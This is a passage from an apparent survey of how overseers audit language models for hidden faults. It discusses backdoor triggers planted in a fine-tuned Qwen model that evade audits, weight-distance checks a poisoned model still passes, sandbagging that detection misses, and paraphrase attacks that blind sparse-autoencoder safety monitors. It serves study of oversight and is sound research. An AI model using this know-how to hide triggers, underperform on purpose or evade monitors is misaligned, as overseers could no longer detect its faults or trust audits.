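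Weak-label supervision provides evidence only from inputs, labels and outputs. This includes agreement, clean samples and performance gap recovered (PGR), so a model with a hidden trigger could still have a PGR of 1.

### What the theorem does not show

The theorem proves only that such pairs can exist. Shakhovska and colleagues don't claim that deployed models typically contain a dormant feature.

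They also conclude that, under the theorem's assumptions, an auditor with black-box access can't rule out this kind of failure before a model is deployed. But the theorem assumes the auditor uses only inputs like the test data. In the simulation, an auditor who could choose any input could change one feature at a time and would soon find the one that shifts the answer. This wouldn't work for a language model, which has too many possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a five-word trigger could be any of 10²⁰ sequences.

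Access to the model's internals may be necessary in such cases, but it may not be sufficient. In the simulation, it makes detection easy because the score is linear. The gradient, which measures how quickly the score changes as *v* changes, equals *W* even when *v* is zero. A deep network could instead contain a unit that computes

max(0, 10*v* − 5)

When *v* is zero, the unit's output is zero, and a small change in *v* leaves the output at zero. The gradient is therefore also zero, so an auditor who measures gradients on the test data would find nothing. The auditor could still read the unit's weights, but would have to recognize them among billions of others.

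Shakhovska and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested a language model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B to predict which Telegram messages people would forward most, and planted a trigger phrase in some training examples. When a fifth of one class's examples contained the phrase, adding it to a message made the model give the attacker's chosen answer 99% of the time, compared with 39% for a model trained without the phrase. Test results on ordinary messages barely changed. An audit of which words influenced the model also missed the trigger, because none of the audited messages contained it.

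The audit was more informative on a linear classifier, where the researchers could compare the poisoned model's weights with those of a clean version. As they strengthened the attack, the distance between the two rose from 0.10 to 0.18. But elsewhere in the paper a model passes if this distance is at most 0.20, so even the most heavily poisoned classifier would have passed, although the attack worked on it 88% of the time. An auditor may also have no clean version for comparison.

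Interventions may have one advantage here, because they can activate a unit that no test input activates. That was a risk in the steering audit, but it could provide a lead in a search for hidden triggers. The auditor would then have to check whether any real input activates the unit, since an unused pathway may be harmless.

### Three levels of causal claim

Joshi and colleagues sort claims about model internals into three levels, which they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Each level requires stronger evidence than the one below it. In their example, a probe that predicts refusals from a layer's activations supports only a claim of association, the lowest level.

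The next level is intervention, in which the researcher replaces the activations and compares refusal rates:

P(refusal | do(*h* = *h*′)) compared with P(refusal)

*h* stands for the activations and *h*′ for their replacement. "Do" means that the researcher set this value rather than just observing it. Suppose the replacement raises the refusal rate from 60% to 90%.

The highest level is counterfactual and concerns one particular event. Suppose a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the model's safeguards, has succeeded. An investigator might ask whether the model would have refused that same prompt if its activations had been different. The rise in refusals from 60% to 90% doesn't answer this, because different changes to individual responses could produce the same average. The intervention might have turned 30% of all responses from compliance into refusal and left the rest alone,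 or it might have turned 40% from compliance into refusal and 10% from refusal into compliance.

To test a counterfactual claim about a language model, a researcher can rerun the same prompt with the same random numbers and change only the activations, which has no equivalent in medicine because a patient can't go back and not take a drug. Joshi and colleagues argue that a counterfactual also requires a model of what stays fixed, and they leave open when activation patching gives the right answer. The problem is clearest for claims about concepts. To find out whether the model would have refused if it had recognized the request as harmful, a researcher must first know which activations represent that recognition.

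Researchers often describe their results in stronger terms than their evidence supports. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found this in 47% to 54% of the claims, depending on how they treated conventional phrases such as "the circuit". For example, a paper might report that a component "encodes" a concept when the experiment showed only that changing the component affects the output. Language models did most of the rating and agreed only moderately with each other. Joshi and colleagues also warn that overstated wording doesn't mean the underlying findings are unreliable.

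### Locating and repairing a fault

A successful intervention shows that changing one part of a model is enough to alter the behaviour, but changing other parts might work as well. Suppose a model refuses requests through pathway A and has pathway B as a backup. Activating A produces a refusal, so A is sufficient. Disabling A has no effect because B takes over, so A isn't necessary. A researcher who only activated A might call it "the refusal mechanism", and one who only disabled it might conclude that it has nothing to do with refusal. Running both experiments avoids these mistakes but doesn't rule out an untested third pathway.

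Researchers may find the right component and still misunderstand what it does. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish and must choose a grammatical gender. In the example, one neuron makes the model choose the masculine form, and in the training data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. The neuron might detect doctors, in which case the model is biased, or it might detect men. Both explanations fit the training data perfectly. To tell which is right, the researcher would need sentences that break the pattern, such as ones about a female doctor or a male nurse.

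Lee and colleagues argue that an explanation of a model should be falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict new behaviour. They judge that none of the four common families of methods they consider meets all three standards, and that sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility. In one case, a feature associated with refusal in chat conversations didn't generalize to ordinary web text.

Showing that a repair works is easier than showing where the fault was, because the overseer can test the repaired model. The repair may not require a diagnosis, as the training in the sandbagging game showed. But the evidence for a repair is again only test results, so the fault may still appear on untested inputs.

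### When a search finds nothing

One clear example from the unmodified model is enough to show that it has a fault, as when the AuditBench investigator confirmed a suspicion in ordinary conversation.

Showing that a fault is absent is much harder. How much a failed search proves depends on how often the same search would find a fault that was there. If the method never raises a false alarm,

P(fault | nothing found) = *b*(1 − *d*) / (*b*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *b*)

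where *b* is the probability of a fault before the search and *d* is the method's detection rate. Suppose *b* is 50%. The best tool in AuditBench had an average success rate of 58%. With that detection rate, a failed search would lower the probability of a fault from 50% to 30%. For the models whose behaviours were hardest to find, the average success rate was 22%, and a failed search would lower the probability only to 44%.

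These detection rates come from planted behaviours, and a fault that developed naturally may be harder to find. Repeating the search helps if the first attempt failed through bad luck, but not if the method is unsuited to the fault. Tan and colleagues' single-layer edit, for example, failed every time on one kind of sandbagging, although the model had the hidden ability.

Training on weak labels has the same limitation as a test for sandbagging, since poor labels may fail to draw out a hidden ability.

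### Explanations read from a stand-in model

Some explanations of a language model come from a second network that imitates part of it. Sparse autoencoders, for example, use their features to reconstruct a layer's activations. A *transcoder* uses similar features to imitate one of the calculations inside a layer. If the second network doesn't match the original closely enough, its features may describe something the original model isn't doing.

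*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) tested whether features remain stable when a sentence is rephrased, comparing the 20 strongest features before and after the change in five small open models. A sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 was the least stable. In its worst layer, only about 8 or 9 of the 20 features remained when one word could be replaced with a synonym, and about 2 remained when the whole sentence could be rephrased. The autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B was more stable, with about 15 and 10 remaining.

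In one example, the input was a question about how to culture a sample using laboratory equipment. At the word "culture", four of the eight strongest features concerned biology, such as cell processes and mould growth. After the attack, none of those four remained in the top eight. A safety monitor that relied on them to detect dangerous biology requests would have missed this one.

For the attack, the researchers recorded the activations for several paraphrases, noted the range of each number, and searched all combinations within those ranges for the worst one. Some of these combinations may never occur in real sentences. The results therefore show how fragile the features could be, but they don't measure how often an ordinary paraphrase would change them.

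Ladner and Althoff also measured how closely the stand-ins match the original. They consider a stand-in faithful if, for every point in the searched region,

largest difference between original and stand-in ≤ δ

for a small enough δ. An attack that finds a large difference shows that δ can't be smaller than that, while a formal verification program calculates a value that the difference can't exceed. In GPT-2, they found a substantial gap at every layer, and it tended to grow in later layers. Retraining the autoencoder at one layer reduced the guaranteed limit by about 90%. Even then, the program could guarantee that only two or three of the 20 strongest features would stay in the top 20.

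The stand-in doesn't necessarily cause this instability. GPT-2's own next-word prediction changed for 21% of the one-word paraphrases. If the model processes two similar sentences differently, a faithful stand-in should show different features for them. Researchers can also correct a stand-in so that it matches the original model on an individual input. Ladner and Althoff object that such corrections partly defeat the stand-in's purpose of reproducing the model's general mechanism.

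Their guarantees so far cover only one layer at a time, not a whole model. Activation patching and ordinary steering also avoid the problem of an unfaithful stand-in, because they change the original model's own activations. An unfaithful stand-in can still help the overseer decide where to look, provided the overseer confirms the suspicion on the original model.

### Which claims the evidence supports

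A guarantee about a stand-in is still narrower than most claims an overseer would want to make about a model. The table compares the claims that weak labels and interventions can support.

| Claim | Weak-label supervision | Interventional diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| The model has a certain average accuracy | Supported if someone checks a random sample against correct answers, and only for similar inputs. Agreement with the weak labels is not enough. | Not supported by the intervention itself, which measures a modified model. |
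| A fault is present | Partly supported. A large gain after training shows that the model had been scoring below its potential, but not why. | Supported if the overseer can reproduce and recognize the fault in the unmodified model. |
| The fault is in a particular place | Not supported. | Partly supported. A change there alters the behaviour on the tested inputs, but other places may do so too. |
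| A repair works | Supported for inputs like those tested, if someone can check the answers. | Supported on the same condition. Success doesn't prove that the diagnosis was right. |
| A fault is absent | Not supported. A clean sample only limits how often the fault occurs on similar inputs. | Not supported. A failed search makes the fault less likely, by an amount that depends on the detection rate. |
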